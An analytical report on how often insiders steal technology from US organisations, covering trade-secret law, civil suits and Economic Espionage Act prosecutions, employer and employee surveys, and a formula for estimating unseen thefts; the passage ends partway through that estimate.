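# Insider theft of technology: how often it happens, why people do it and how they are caught

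## What insider theft is and where the evidence comes from

Insider theft occurs when someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's systems or information deliberately takes its confidential technology without permission. The insider may be a current or former employee, a contractor or a business partner. The technology may be source code, a formula, engineering drawings or research results. The insider may want it for a new job, their own company, a paying buyer or a foreign state.

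Much of what researchers know about insiders comes from CERT, a division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT staff have collected cases since a joint study with the US Secret Service in 2001. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) describes CERT's categories. In sabotage, the insider uses computer systems to harm an organisation or a person. In fraud, the insider alters or deletes data for personal gain, or steals information such as card numbers that leads to a fraud. In theft of intellectual property, the insider uses computer systems to take the organisation's own creations, such as code or designs. CERT studies national-security espionage, where the material is classified government information, as a separate category. The later list in *Common Sense Guide to Managing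 Insider* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) also includes misuse of access, accidents and workplace violence.

A count of "insider incidents" can therefore include an employee who emails a file to the wrong address, so it is a poor guide to how many engineers take designs with them when they leave. Different kinds of insider also tend to hold different jobs. According to Hanley and colleagues, fraud cases often involve clerical and data-entry staff, while saboteurs tend to be technically skilled people with privileged access to several essential systems. Those who steal intellectual property are typically scientists, engineers or salespeople. Theft was also the smallest of the three main categories in CERT's database at the time, with 83 cases against 168 of fraud and 120 of sabotage, so an average over all insiders mostly describes people who stole no technology.

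### Trade secrets and the law

The US Congress created two criminal offences for this conduct in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and added a civil claim in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. All three concern trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

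The measures need not be perfect. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites the tyre-maker Goodyear, which fenced its factory in Topeka, sent visitors through a checkpoint and made them sign confidentiality agreements and promise to take no photographs. An appeals court held that a jury could find these measures reasonable, and that a company need not hide machines from the employees who work on them. The test for the second condition used to be whether the public knew the information. Read literally, that test made a technique secret even if every engineer in the industry knew it, as long as nobody outside did. In 2016 Congress changed the test to whether the information is known to people who could profit from it.

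"Proper means" include reverse engineering, which is taking a product apart to learn how it works, and independent derivation. A rival that develops the same design on its own has not stolen it.

Economic espionage, a crime under section 1831 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality or agent. The benefit may be economic, strategic or reputational. A foreign company counts only if it acts for a foreign government or if a government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. An engineer who takes designs to an ordinary private firm abroad has therefore not committed economic espionage under this law, even if news reports use the term. The maximum penalty for an individual is 15 years in prison and, ordinarily, a fine of $5 million.

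Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, does cover that engineer. The prosecution must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to gain economically, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Neither the gain nor the injury has to happen. But if the thief didn't intend anyone else to profit, there is no offence under section 1832, so an insider who takes a secret purely out of conviction may fall outside it. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and, ordinarily, a $250,000 fine. A court can convict one person of both offences. Mondaq's *When Trusted Access Becomes a Threat* reports that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of both in January 2026.

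Three further points affect how one should read a count of convictions:

- Section 1832 once had a hole in it. In 2012 an appeals court held that it reached only secrets tied to a product that the owner sold, or meant to sell, in commerce. Congress rewrote the clause the same year to cover any product or service used in commerce, which takes in software that a firm runs for itself and never sells.
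- Attempt and conspiracy carry the same penalties as the completed crime. In one case that the Congressional Research Service cites, the court thought it irrelevant that the defendants never received a real trade secret, since they believed they were getting one. A conviction is therefore not always evidence that technology was lost.
- Judges disagree about what the thief must have known. The Justice Department's position is that it is enough to know that the information belonged to someone else and that the taking was unauthorised. An appeals court took much the same view in 2023, but a trial judge in 2009 had required proof that the defendant knew he possessed a trade secret.

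The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court without waiting for a prosecutor. The owner has three years to sue from the date they discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay for the owner's loss and any unjust gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. The claim is easier to prove than the crime because the owner does not have to show an intent to injure. Someone who uses a secret while having reason to know that they owed a duty of confidence can be liable, even if they first learned it legitimately at work.

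Not every unauthorised disclosure is theft. Section 1833, as reproduced by WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

### What a worker may take to a rival

The law lets people use some of what they learn at work after they leave. Hrdy (2019), in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, found that courts in all fifty states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. The rule's original purpose was to let people improve at their trade and then practise it elsewhere.

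Suppose an engineer spends five years at a chip company and becomes good at laying out circuits. She may sell that skill to anyone, but she may not take the layout of the company's unreleased chip, which is a secret. Some of her other knowledge is harder to classify. For example, she remembers that the company tried three ways of cooling the chip and that two of them failed. Nobody outside the company knows this, and it would save a competitor months, but it is also part of her experience as an engineer.

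Hrdy argues that courts often handle such cases badly. Many ask only whether outsiders already know the information, or whether the employee knew it before taking the job. If the answer to both is no, they treat the information as protectable without asking whether it has become part of the employee's general skill. Employers can fairly reply that they must share secrets with staff to use them, and would share less if employees could keep whatever they absorbed. The paradox Hrdy describes is that the law lets employees keep their general skill and also protects the secrets employers share with them.

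The Justice Department has argued that memorising a trade secret can be theft, even if the person takes no files, but it concedes that the 1996 Act does not cover people who use skills they developed lawfully. It advises companies that have no evidence of copying to consider a civil suit first, because a defendant prosecuted over what they remembered can argue that "great minds think alike". Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It out of My Head*, describes continuing uncertainty over remembered information. The cases that reach a verdict tend to involve people who copied something.

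In most of the United States, an employer can avoid some of this by contract. A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for a time after leaving, and most states enforce one that is reasonable in duration and area, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2025). Many secrets are out of date after a year's delay, and the agreement applies without anyone having to decide which of the employee's knowledge was secret and which was skill.

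The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids, with a few exceptions, every contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872, and the exceptions mainly concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In the leading case, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (available on FindLaw), an accounting firm had made a tax manager promise not to serve certain of its clients for up to 18 months after he left. The firm argued that such a limited restraint was lawful because he could still practise as an accountant, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2008. Since January 2024 the statute itself has voided employee non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", and a companion provision, quoted in Snell & Wilmer's *Non Compete Are Not Only Void in California*, makes them unenforceable even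 if the employee signed in another state. A federal ban would have extended a similar rule to the whole country, but the Federal Trade Commission abandoned it in September 2025, according to the California Dental Association's *Noncompete agreements are void and prohibited by law in California*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Their researchers can resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday, and the employer's main legal protection is the law of secrets and confidentiality. But a federal court hearing a trade-secret claim may not bar someone from taking a job, and may attach conditions to the job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". California employers therefore have to rely on the distinction between skill and secrets where employers elsewhere could use a non-compete, and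 that distinction is not sharp.

### Four kinds of evidence

CERT maintains the best-known case database. Gardner and colleagues put it at more than 3,000 incidents of all types, each ending in a conviction or a finding of civil liability. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) list its sources as court documents, Justice Department press releases and news reports. The database normally omits thefts that companies dealt with privately. CERT's definition also requires the use of information technology, so it strictly excludes an employee who only carries paper out of the building.

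Histories of espionage come largely from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses PERSEREC's files to describe 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. The files contain a lot of detail on motive and background, but most of the 209 passed government secrets to a foreign state, and commercial theft is a small part of the collection. It also omits spies whom nobody has identified, just as a list drawn up in 1984 would have omitted Walker.

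Court records come from cases brought by prosecutors and by companies that sue, and researchers use them as data. *The prince of insiders* (Butavicius and Grobler, 2024), for example, is a statistical study of 86 cases of intellectual-property theft drawn from court documents. Such records contain dates, file names and sometimes the insider's own messages. They omit every theft that the owner chose not to pursue. They also include accusations against people who took nothing, because a complaint gives only one side's account.

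Anonymous surveys are the only one of the four sources that can detect thefts that left no public trace. Security companies, magazines and academics run them, and CERT has helped with some. Employers can report only the thefts they noticed, and employees may not admit to theirs. The questions can also be vague, so an employee who says yes to having "taken data" may mean a customer list or a presentation they were proud of. Gardner and colleagues think surveys are limited by doubts about validity and by the sensitivity of the subject, and they prefer to collect incidents. Collecting incidents is a reasonable way to study how thefts unfold, but it does not help much in estimating how many there are.

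### The selection problem

Estimates of insider theft based on the cases that become public can miss most of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that insiders commit 100 thefts in a year. Employers never notice 60 of them. They discover another 34 but settle them quietly, and the insider returns the files, signs an agreement and leaves. Only the remaining six reach court, so a count of court cases would miss 94 thefts.

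The six cases that reach court are not a random sample of the 100 thefts, so multiplying them by the right number would correct the total but not the mix. Suppose 80 of the insiders were taking work to a new job in the same country and 20 were stealing for a foreign buyer. If prosecutors care more about foreign buyers, three cases of each sort might reach court. Half the court cases would then involve a foreign buyer, compared with a fifth of the thefts. A security manager who relied on the court files would focus too much on foreign buyers and too little on employees leaving for domestic jobs.

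Court files can misrepresent methods in the same way. If 30 of the 100 insiders photographed their screens or memorised what they needed, and none of the 30 was noticed, the files would contain only thieves who left a trail of downloads, and it would look as though all thieves do. Court files can also misrepresent trends. If prosecutors double their efforts the following year, the court cases may rise from six to 12 while the number of thefts stays at 100.

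A survey of employers could in principle add the 34 quiet settlements to the six court cases, if the employers answered candidly. Counting the other 60 would require asking the thieves.

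## How many cases reach the courts

The thefts that reach court are the only ones anyone can count directly. Owners of trade secrets filed more than 1,500 lawsuits in US federal courts in 2025, the highest number on record, according to Lex Machina (2026), a company that compiles statistics from court filings. Criminal cases are far rarer. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) found around 10 to 15 prosecutions a year under the Economic Espionage Act. If that pace has held, there are at least a hundred civil suits for every prosecution.

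### Civil suits and why they have increased

Federal filings dipped during the pandemic and then recovered. LexisNexis' *Leading Practitioners Break Down Record Surge in Trade Secret Litigation* puts the increase in 2025 at roughly 20%, which implies about 1,250 suits in 2024. Suits in California's federal courts rose from 120 to 208 in a year, according to the Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026). That rise is about a third of the national increase.

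The courts' own statistics give a much lower number. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit* lists 609 suits under the 2016 Defend Trade Secrets Act in the year to September 2021, and 636, 665, 708 and 778 in the next four years. Most of the gap is probably due to how the two counts classify cases. The official table puts each suit under one heading, so a complaint that an engineer broke her contract and also took designs may appear as a contract case. Lex Machina counts any suit that contains a trade-secret claim, including one that relies only on state law. More than 80% of the suits it counted in 2025, or at least 1,200, included a claim under the Act, so about a third of these must be under other headings in the official table.

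I would trust neither figure as a total, because both leave out the state courts, where an owner can sue under state law.

The 2016 statute increased the number of federal cases. Before it, owners could bring a trade secret claim in federal court only if the parties came from different states and enough money was at stake, or if they could attach it to a federal claim. The new Act let any owner sue there if the secret was used in interstate commerce, and JD Supra's *Federal Trade Secret Cases Increase 30%* reports the rise that followed. James Gale, a lawyer quoted in *Littler, Ogletree Pace Firms as Trade Secret Suits Hold Steady*, thought that owners would previously have filed many of the new federal cases in state court. Filings then levelled off, as one would expect if the Act had mainly moved existing disputes from state to federal court.

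The Act was already nine years old in 2025, so that year's surge needs another explanation. The lawyers on the LexisNexis panel offered several. Damages have become very large. In May 2025, for example, an Arkansas jury awarded Zest Labs more than $200 million against Walmart. Disputes over artificial intelligence have multiplied. Employers are also unsure whether courts will enforce their non-compete agreements, which gives them more reason to plead theft of secrets instead. That last reason does little to explain cases in California, where employers could hardly use non-competes anyway.

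Jacob Pritt, a lawyer on the panel, said he was shocked early in his career by how many people took information and went "down the street to work for a competitor". He also thought companies were "wising up to it". If he is right, some of the growth in lawsuits comes from employers noticing thefts they would once have missed, and the number could keep rising for years without any rise in theft.

Employers may also sue to discourage employees from leaving, and they can gain from such a suit even with weak evidence. According to Lex Machina, trade-secret cases that went to trial between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 1,124 days, or about three years, to get there. A start-up that has just hired a rival's engineer may not be able to pay lawyers for that long, and the engineer's former colleagues will notice what happened to her. It is hard to tell from court dockets how often employers sue for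 this reason, because a complaint meant to frighten staff looks much like one from an employer with a real loss.

### Technology or customer lists

The number of the 1,500 suits that concern technology is unknown, because the official tables do not record what the defendant allegedly took. A trade secret can as easily be a client list as a chip design. Indirect evidence suggests that many of the suits have nothing to do with engineering. The most active plaintiffs from 2021 to 2023 were mainly banks and insurers, according to Claims Journal (2024). Some may have been protecting trading software, but a financial firm whose adviser leaves for a competitor is probably worried about losing clients.

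A second sign is that 60% of trade-secret suits after the 2016 Act overlapped with commercial litigation such as contract disputes, and only 6% included a patent claim, according to Lex Machina data reported by JD Supra. The patent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A company often chooses between patenting an invention, which means publishing it, and keeping it secret, so a suit over stolen technology may well involve no patent.

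By contrast, the vast majority of criminal prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act involved manufacturing processes or high-technology industries, according to *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020), a chapter of a legal treatise. The defendants typically took schematics, formulas, samples or source code, which a competitor would need to reproduce a product. Very few cases concerned price lists or customer data. A larger share of prosecutions therefore involves technology theft, though the sample is far smaller.

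### Whom the owners accuse

*A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder, Sapoznikow and colleagues, 2010) examines who gets sued. David Almeling, a litigator at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, and his colleagues searched for federal trial court opinions that contained the phrase "trade secret" at least three times. They found 4,162 from 1950 to 2007, too many to read, so they drew a random quarter of them, 1,041. They added all 482 opinions from 2008 to see how modern courts behaved.

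The study included an opinion only if the court had expressly decided a substantive question of trade-secret law, and only at certain stages of a case, such as a request for an early injunction or a decision after trial. This left 394 cases, 273 from the earlier period and 121 from 2008. About three-quarters of the opinions the search found failed the test, which is a reason to be cautious about any count that relies on keywords. Two authors independently read a tenth of the randomly chosen cases to check that they were coding them the same way.

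In more than 85% of the 394 cases, the accused was an employee or business partner of the owner. The team's follow-up study of state appeal courts drew on 2,077 decisions from 1995 to 2009 and coded 358 of them, according to *New Article on Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts Released* (2011). *Just the Stats Please Round II* reports that the share in that study was 93%.

The studies don't show that insiders commit about nine in ten thefts of trade secrets, because an owner can sue only someone it can identify. A company knows the name and new employer of a departing engineer who copies a folder, but it may never identify a hacker in another country who does the same. Suits will therefore include a larger share of insiders than thefts do. The usual definition of an insider also covers business partners, such as a supplier that received drawings under a confidentiality agreement, and their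 thefts have little to do with whether a company's own staff are stealing.

The studies also count accusations, and Almeling, Snyder and colleagues present their figures as statistics about judicial decisions only. The latest opinions in either study date from 2009, before the federal civil statute and before most companies kept their designs in cloud storage.

### How the suits end

Most suits end without a court deciding whether anyone stole anything. In the year to September 2025, 630 suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act came to an end, and U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* shows how far each had got:

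| Stage at which the suit ended | Suits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No court action | 131 | 21% |
| Court action, but before pretrial | 333 | 53% |
| During or after pretrial | 157 | 25% |
| During or after trial | 9 | 1.4% |

Nine trials from 630 suits is a rate of about 1.4%, more than three times the rate for federal civil cases as a whole. The law blog Written Description (2016) reports a higher figure from a study of federal cases from 2000 to 2014, in which about 6% of the trade-secret cases filed reached a verdict. On either figure, more than 90% of suits produce no verdict.

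A judge can find against a defendant without a trial, so the share of suits that end with no finding of theft is a little lower than the table suggests. The owner can, for example, win by default if the defendant never responds, or win at summary judgment, where a judge decides the case because the important facts are not in dispute. But summary judgment tends to favour the accused, who won more than half of those decisions in the 2010 study. Lex Machina's *Trade Secret Litigation Report 2018* (2018) adds that defendants tend to win at this stage because the owner has failed to show that it had a protectable secret. A defendant who wins for that reason may still have copied the files.

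About 65% of the suits that ended between 2023 and 2025 probably settled, according to Lex Machina. Outsiders usually cannot tell from the court file why a case settled. An engineer may have returned a laptop full of drawings and promised not to use them, or a small company may have paid to end a case that it would have won.

In many cases, a court comes closest to judging the evidence at a hearing on a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant until trial. Pritt describes such a hearing as "basically a trial". Experts examine devices, witnesses testify and the judge decides whom to believe, all within weeks. The 2018 report found that these decisions tend to favour owners, and Almeling's team found owners twice as likely to win early relief against employees as against business partners. One reason may be that the evidence against employees is better, since an employer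 can search its own computers for traces of copying. These rulings are still provisional, and judges make them before either side has all the documents.

Owners whose suits reach trial tend to win. Their win rate is a poor guide to the suits that ended earlier, because the weakest claims usually end before trial.

### Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act

The Justice Department reports annually on its intellectual-property work, but it cannot readily count the insiders it prosecutes. Its database can sort prosecutions by the statute charged but not by the type of defendant, according to the *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2023*. Researchers have instead compiled their own lists from court records. Besides Fang and Li's, the main one is in Kim (2021), *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, a study that the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, helped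 to lead.

| Source | Period | Cases | Defendants | Section 1831 (economic espionage) | Section 1832 (theft of trade secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* | 1996–2019 | 206 | not given | 18 cases | 188 cases |
| Kim | 1996–2020 | 190 | 276 | 31 defendants, 20 of them also charged under 1832 | 245 defendants charged under this section alone |
| Fang and Li | 1996–June 2021 | 253 | 419 | 49 defendants | 393 defendants, some also charged under 1831 |

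Economic espionage makes up roughly a tenth of the cases on each of the three lists. This probably understates how often a foreign state was involved. The link to a foreign government is difficult to prove, and the sentencing guidelines treat the two offences similarly. According to the treatise, prosecutors may therefore charge the simpler offence even when they have some evidence that a foreign government was involved.

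Most of the people charged were current or former employees of the company whose information they took, according to the treatise, which gives no percentage. But in one case from the early 2010s, the four named defendants allegedly broke into the networks of Microsoft and several game developers from outside and copied unreleased software. All four pleaded guilty to other charges. In Kim's data, only 3% of the cases involved alleged theft from a university or government laboratory, and the rest concerned businesses.

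The lists disagree partly because the cases are hard to find. For an earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, Kim searched PACER, the federal courts' online records system, for every case charged under the Act up to July 2015 and found 136. A list kept by a firm of defence lawyers included 43 more. Ten of these were in two districts whose websites do not allow a search by statute. One of the two is the Central District of California, the busiest venue for civil trade-secret suits in 2025. The other 33 were in districts where the search should have worked, and Kim suspects that clerks had entered the charge incorrectly.

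Adding the missing cases brings the total to 179 by mid-2015, close to the roughly 175 that the treatise lists to the end of that year. The true average over the Act's first two decades was therefore probably about nine cases a year. Older published totals are lower. For example, Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012) counts about 124 cases in the first 16 years, while the treatise lists 149 to the end of 2012.

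Lists based on this Act alone miss some prosecutions for stealing technology, because prosecutors also use the laws on wire fraud, computer misuse and the transport of stolen goods. In 2015, for example, they charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with wire fraud for allegedly sending colleagues in China the design of a device called a pocket heater. The blueprints turned out to show a different device, and the government dropped the case. None of the three case counts includes Xi's prosecution, which would not belong in a count of thefts either.

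### Convictions and dismissals

Criminal cases are much more likely than civil suits to end with a finding against the defendant. Of the defendants in Kim's data whose cases had finished, 70% were convicted of stealing trade secrets and another 11% of fraud or another serious crime. A further 16% had all charges dropped or were acquitted by a jury. The remaining 2% or so pleaded guilty only to making false statements or a similar offence arising from the investigation.

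Fang and Li found a lower rate. Cases against 314 of their 419 defendants had closed, and about 60% of those 314 were convicted of at least one charge under the Act. Roughly 15% were convicted only of other offenses, and 69 defendants, or 22%, were acquitted or had their cases dismissed. The two studies cover different sets of cases, and Fang and Li include 35 companies among the defendants, which may explain some of the difference. They also leave 33 fugitives out of the closed cases, while Kim generally leaves out people charged while abroad. The rates therefore describe defendants whom prosecutors could bring to court.

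Most convictions came from guilty pleas (207, compared with 38 at trial). A plea is better evidence of theft than a civil settlement because the defendant admits to a crime, although some people plead guilty to avoid the risk of a long sentence. Dismissals are harder to interpret because, as Kim notes, prosecutors may drop a case when a judge excludes key evidence. The 16% and the 22% are therefore upper limits on the share of defendants who were wrongly accused of theft and whose cases prosecutors dropped or lost.

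### What moves the number of prosecutions

Prosecutors can bring only as many cases as they and the FBI have the staff to prepare. Dreyfuss and Lobel, two legal scholars, link the growth in prosecutions after the Act's early years to the extra resources the FBI put into trade-secret investigations. The law firm Perkins Coie counted about 96 cases from 1996 to January 2009, or some seven a year, and 69 during the eight years of the Obama administration, or between eight and nine a year. Civil filings and the economy's stock of valuable software grew far more over the same period, which suggests that the number of prosecutions depends more on capacity and priorities than on the amount of theft.

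The number of defendants rose more steeply than the number of cases. By Kim's figures, prosecutors charged an average of 9.7 people a year before the Obama administration, 13.1 during it and 16.3 in the first three years of the Trump administration that followed. This is partly because cases became larger. Perkins Coie noticed more prosecutions of wide conspiracies with several defendants, and one such case can add five people to the total for a single theft.

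In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute the theft of American technology for China's benefit. Ryan Fayhee, a former prosecutor, told The Washington Times (2019) that it had brought more resources and cohesion to these prosecutions. Yet the treatise lists 11 cases in 2018 and nine in 2019, about as many as in the years around 2010. According to Kim, most charges under the initiative did not allege an attempt to steal secrets, so it affected this count less than its publicity suggested.

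The Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names and 51% of those with Western names. CERT and other researchers find many of their cases through these releases, so their collections will tend to contain too many thefts for China and too few for US competitors. The numbers of thefts for the two countries are closer in court records than in news coverage. Kim found that the alleged beneficiary was in China in 46% of cases and in the United States in 42%. In Fang and Li's larger set, the figures were 36% for China and 51% for the United States.

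China's figures are hard to compare with American ones because they combine trade secret cases with other intellectual-property crimes. Chinese prosecutors handled 13,767 intellectual-property crime cases involving 33,805 people in 2024, according to MLex's *Chinese prosecutors review efforts on IP protection in report on 2024* (2025). Trademarks accounted for 81% of the cases, and copyright and trade secrets for the rest, so fewer than about 2,600 concerned trade secrets. A comparison with the ten or so American prosecutions a year would first need to exclude the copyright cases.

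## Estimating the thefts that never reach court

Employers handle most insider cases internally. Hanley and colleagues report that respondents to the 2010 CyberSecurity Watch Survey, which CERT ran with the Secret Service, Deloitte and *CSO Magazine*, said they handled 72% of insider events internally, without legal action or law enforcement. The survey had 500 respondents, according to Help Net Security's *Many cybercrimes go unreported*.

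Later surveys gave similar results. The figure was 70% in 2011 and 75% in 2014, the latter according to the security company Proofpoint, although its wording suggests a share of organisations rather than incidents. CERT Division's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), which covers incidents in 2015 at about 400 organisations, reports a slight increase in cases taken outside the company, but most organisations still preferred to deal with them in-house.

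All of these surveys count fraud, sabotage and accidents along with theft. Few companies would call the police about an accident, so the figures may overstate how often companies keep quiet about stolen technology.

For *Cybercrime against Businesses, 2005* (Rantala, 2008), the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked a random sample of nearly 36,000 businesses which computer crimes they had detected in 2005. Of the 7,492 that answered the question on intellectual property theft, 227 (3%) had detected one. Among victims that had some idea who was responsible, 84% suspected an insider. Only 27% of the victims that answered a question about reporting had told law enforcement, compared with 72% of embezzlement victims. Companies therefore seem much more willing to report an employee who steals money than one who steals intellectual property.

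The 27% comes from only 109 businesses. The survey had a 23% response rate, which the Bureau thought too low to support national estimates. The Bureau's definition of intellectual property also included copyrighted and patented material, though 70% of the victims that gave details had lost trade secrets.

### Why companies keep quiet

In the 2005 survey, 272 businesses had not reported a computer theft of some kind, including fraud. Most (72%) had told someone within the business and apparently considered that enough, while 28% thought they had nothing to gain from reporting. Only 8% mentioned publicity or a loss of confidence, although fear of bad publicity is a common explanation for not reporting. A company worried about its reputation might not admit it to the Justice Department, but the other reasons are easy to believe. A lawsuit can take three years to reach trial, and an engineer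 who has copied some files may return them after one letter from a lawyer.

Other companies want to act but can't. In the 2016 survey, 31% of organisations said they could not identify the person behind an incident, and a quarter said they had too little information for legal action. Both problems are probably worse for theft of technology than for sabotage, because copying leaves the original in place.

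Some figures on unreported incidents are less alarming than they sound. One study reported that more than 78% of respondents had seen an unreported insider breach within their company, but TaoSecurity's *Insider Threat Study* (2006), a blog post about that study, points out that the question also covered "any other organization in your industry". A single well-known incident at one bank could have led every banker in the sample to say yes. Dark Reading's *Companies Fall Short on Mandatory Reporting of Cybercrimes* (2020) reports that 62% of 2,051 security professionals surveyed by ISACA, a professional association, thought their companies under-reported cybercrime. The survey measured opinion and included attacks by outsiders.

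Surveys of employers also tend to report the share of organisations that had an incident, rather than a base rate per employee. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) shows that between 34% and 55% of organisations reported an insider incident in surveys from 2004 to 2018. That share depends heavily on the size of the organisations surveyed. If employees everywhere are equally honest, and one in 10,000 steals something each year, a company with 100 staff has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year and a company with 10,000 staff has a 63% chance.

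### What departing staff admit

Employees who leave a company know about thefts that it never noticed. Several surveys have asked them about what they took. The best documented is Ponemon Institute's *Data Loss Risks During Downsizing* (2009), which the security company Symantec sponsored. The institute invited about 350,000 US consumers to take part and received 26,000 replies. It kept the replies of the 945 people who had lost or changed a job in the past year, had used a work computer and had needed proprietary information for their work.

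Of the leavers surveyed, 59% said yes to the question "Did you keep any company information after leaving your former employer?" Among those who kept something, 79% had no permission to do so. About 47% of all the leavers therefore kept information without permission.

"Any company information" is a broad category. The most common items were email lists, which 65% of the takers kept, followed by non-financial business information such as memos (45%) and customer information (39%). A third of those who took information without permission thought it had no value to the company. Only 3% of the takers, or about 17 people, kept source code. The survey is also a poor guide to engineers, since only 1% of the sample had worked in research and development. If all 17 came from that group or from corporate IT, which made up another 20% of the sample, about one in 12 of these more technical staff took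 code.

The survey took place during a recession, and 37% of respondents had been asked to leave their jobs. This matters because people who distrusted their employer were much more likely to take something. The Ponemon Institute's text understates the difference by reporting that 61% of respondents with an unfavourable view took data, when its chart shows that 61% of those who took data had an unfavourable view. The chart implies that about 82% of the people who distrusted their employer kept something, compared with about 25% of those who trusted it. At a company whose staff mostly leave on good terms, the overall share might be much closer to 25% than to the survey's 59%.

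A later Symantec survey had a similar result. Half of the employees who had left or lost a job in the previous 12 months had kept confidential data, and 40% planned to use it in a new job, according to the news report *Trade secrets theft linked to ex-employees* (2013).

Imperva, another security company, surveyed 1,000 workers in London. Out-Law's *70% of workers would take corporate data when leaving a company* reports that 70% had "clear plans to take something" when they left. People don't always carry out such plans, but Duane Morris' *Valuable Corporate Data Leaving with Employees* reports that 72% said they had already taken information from a past employer, mostly personnel material, marketing information and customer records. A smaller share, 27%, intended to take intellectual property.

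The software company Code42 has published several surveys, and they are easy to confuse:

- In 2018, 72% of chief executives and 49% of business leaders admitted taking intellectual property from previous employers, according to Winston & Strawn's *Study Finds Majority of CEOs Create Data Risks for Their Employers*. Most of the chief executives also thought that the work they did belonged to them.
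- In 2019, 63% of respondents admitted taking data from a past employer. Grimes (2020), in *Code42 Report Finds Companies Are Not Sufficiently Combatting Risk*, notes that the sample consisted of 1,028 information security leaders and 615 managers who oversaw security software. They were the people responsible for preventing it.
- Code42's *2020 Data Exposure Report* (2020) covered 4,505 office workers in the United States, Britain and the German-speaking countries. It also features the number 63%, but this time it is the share of admitted takers who had done it more than once. The report does not say how many people admitted taking anything.

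In 2022 the company went further, estimating that a business has a 37% chance of losing intellectual property when an employee quits, according to BetaNews' *Businesses have a one-in-three chance of losing IP when an employee quits*. At that rate, a company with 10,000 staff, a fifth of whom quit each year, would lose intellectual property about twice a day. The estimate is believable only if almost any file counts as intellectual property.

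Symantec, Imperva and Code42 all sell security products, and Code42's main business is software that detects insiders taking data, so all three have an obvious interest in large numbers. That doesn't mean the respondents lied, and some people who took valuable designs presumably hid it even in an anonymous survey. The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the broad questions and in the headlines, where the result is called theft. The 2009 report says that 59% of leavers "are stealing company data", but that figure includes people who said they had permission.

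These surveys are good evidence that keeping some of an employer's files is common, perhaps even normal. They contain very little about how many people take technology that a competitor would pay for.

### From known cases to a rate

Another approach is to start from the known cases and correct for the ones that never come to light:

r = K / (N × T × d)

Here r is the base rate, the share of staff who steal technology in a year. K is the number of known cases, N is the number of staff and T is the number of years over which the cases occurred, so N × T is the number of staff-years. The detection share, d, is the fraction of all thefts that come to light.

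Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers has found two thefts in five years, and only one theft in ten is found. The formula gives 2 / (1,000 × 5 × 0.1), or 0.4% a year. That amounts to 20 thefts in five years, 18 of which the company never found.

If K counts lawsuits, d must be the share of thefts that lead to a lawsuit, which is smaller than the share that employers notice. K and N must also cover the same kind of people, so if K counts suits against bankers, N must be the number of bankers.

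The number of US technology workers, N, depends on which occupations one includes. Ten million is a reasonable round assumption if N covers everyone who works in computing, engineering and science. If N were half that, all the rates below would double.

K is also uncertain. If about 85% of the 1,500 federal suits filed in 2025 accuse insiders, as in the older sample of court opinions, and half of those concern technology, which is a guess, K is about 600.

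The largest uncertainty is in d, which combines the share of thefts that employers notice with the share of noticed thefts that they take to court. The surveys of employers suggest that they take no more than about a quarter of noticed thefts to court. We have no comparable figure for the share they notice, but many companies hardly check. In Code42's 2020 survey, 87% of workers said that no former employer had ever checked whether they had taken data. In the 2009 survey, 82% of leavers said their company had not reviewed what they were taking with them.

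Three values of d cover a plausible range:

- **High, 25%.** Employers notice every theft and sue over a quarter of them. This is close to a ceiling.
- **Middle, 5%.** Employers notice one theft in five and sue over a quarter of those.
- **Low, 1%.** Employers notice one theft in ten and sue over a tenth of those.

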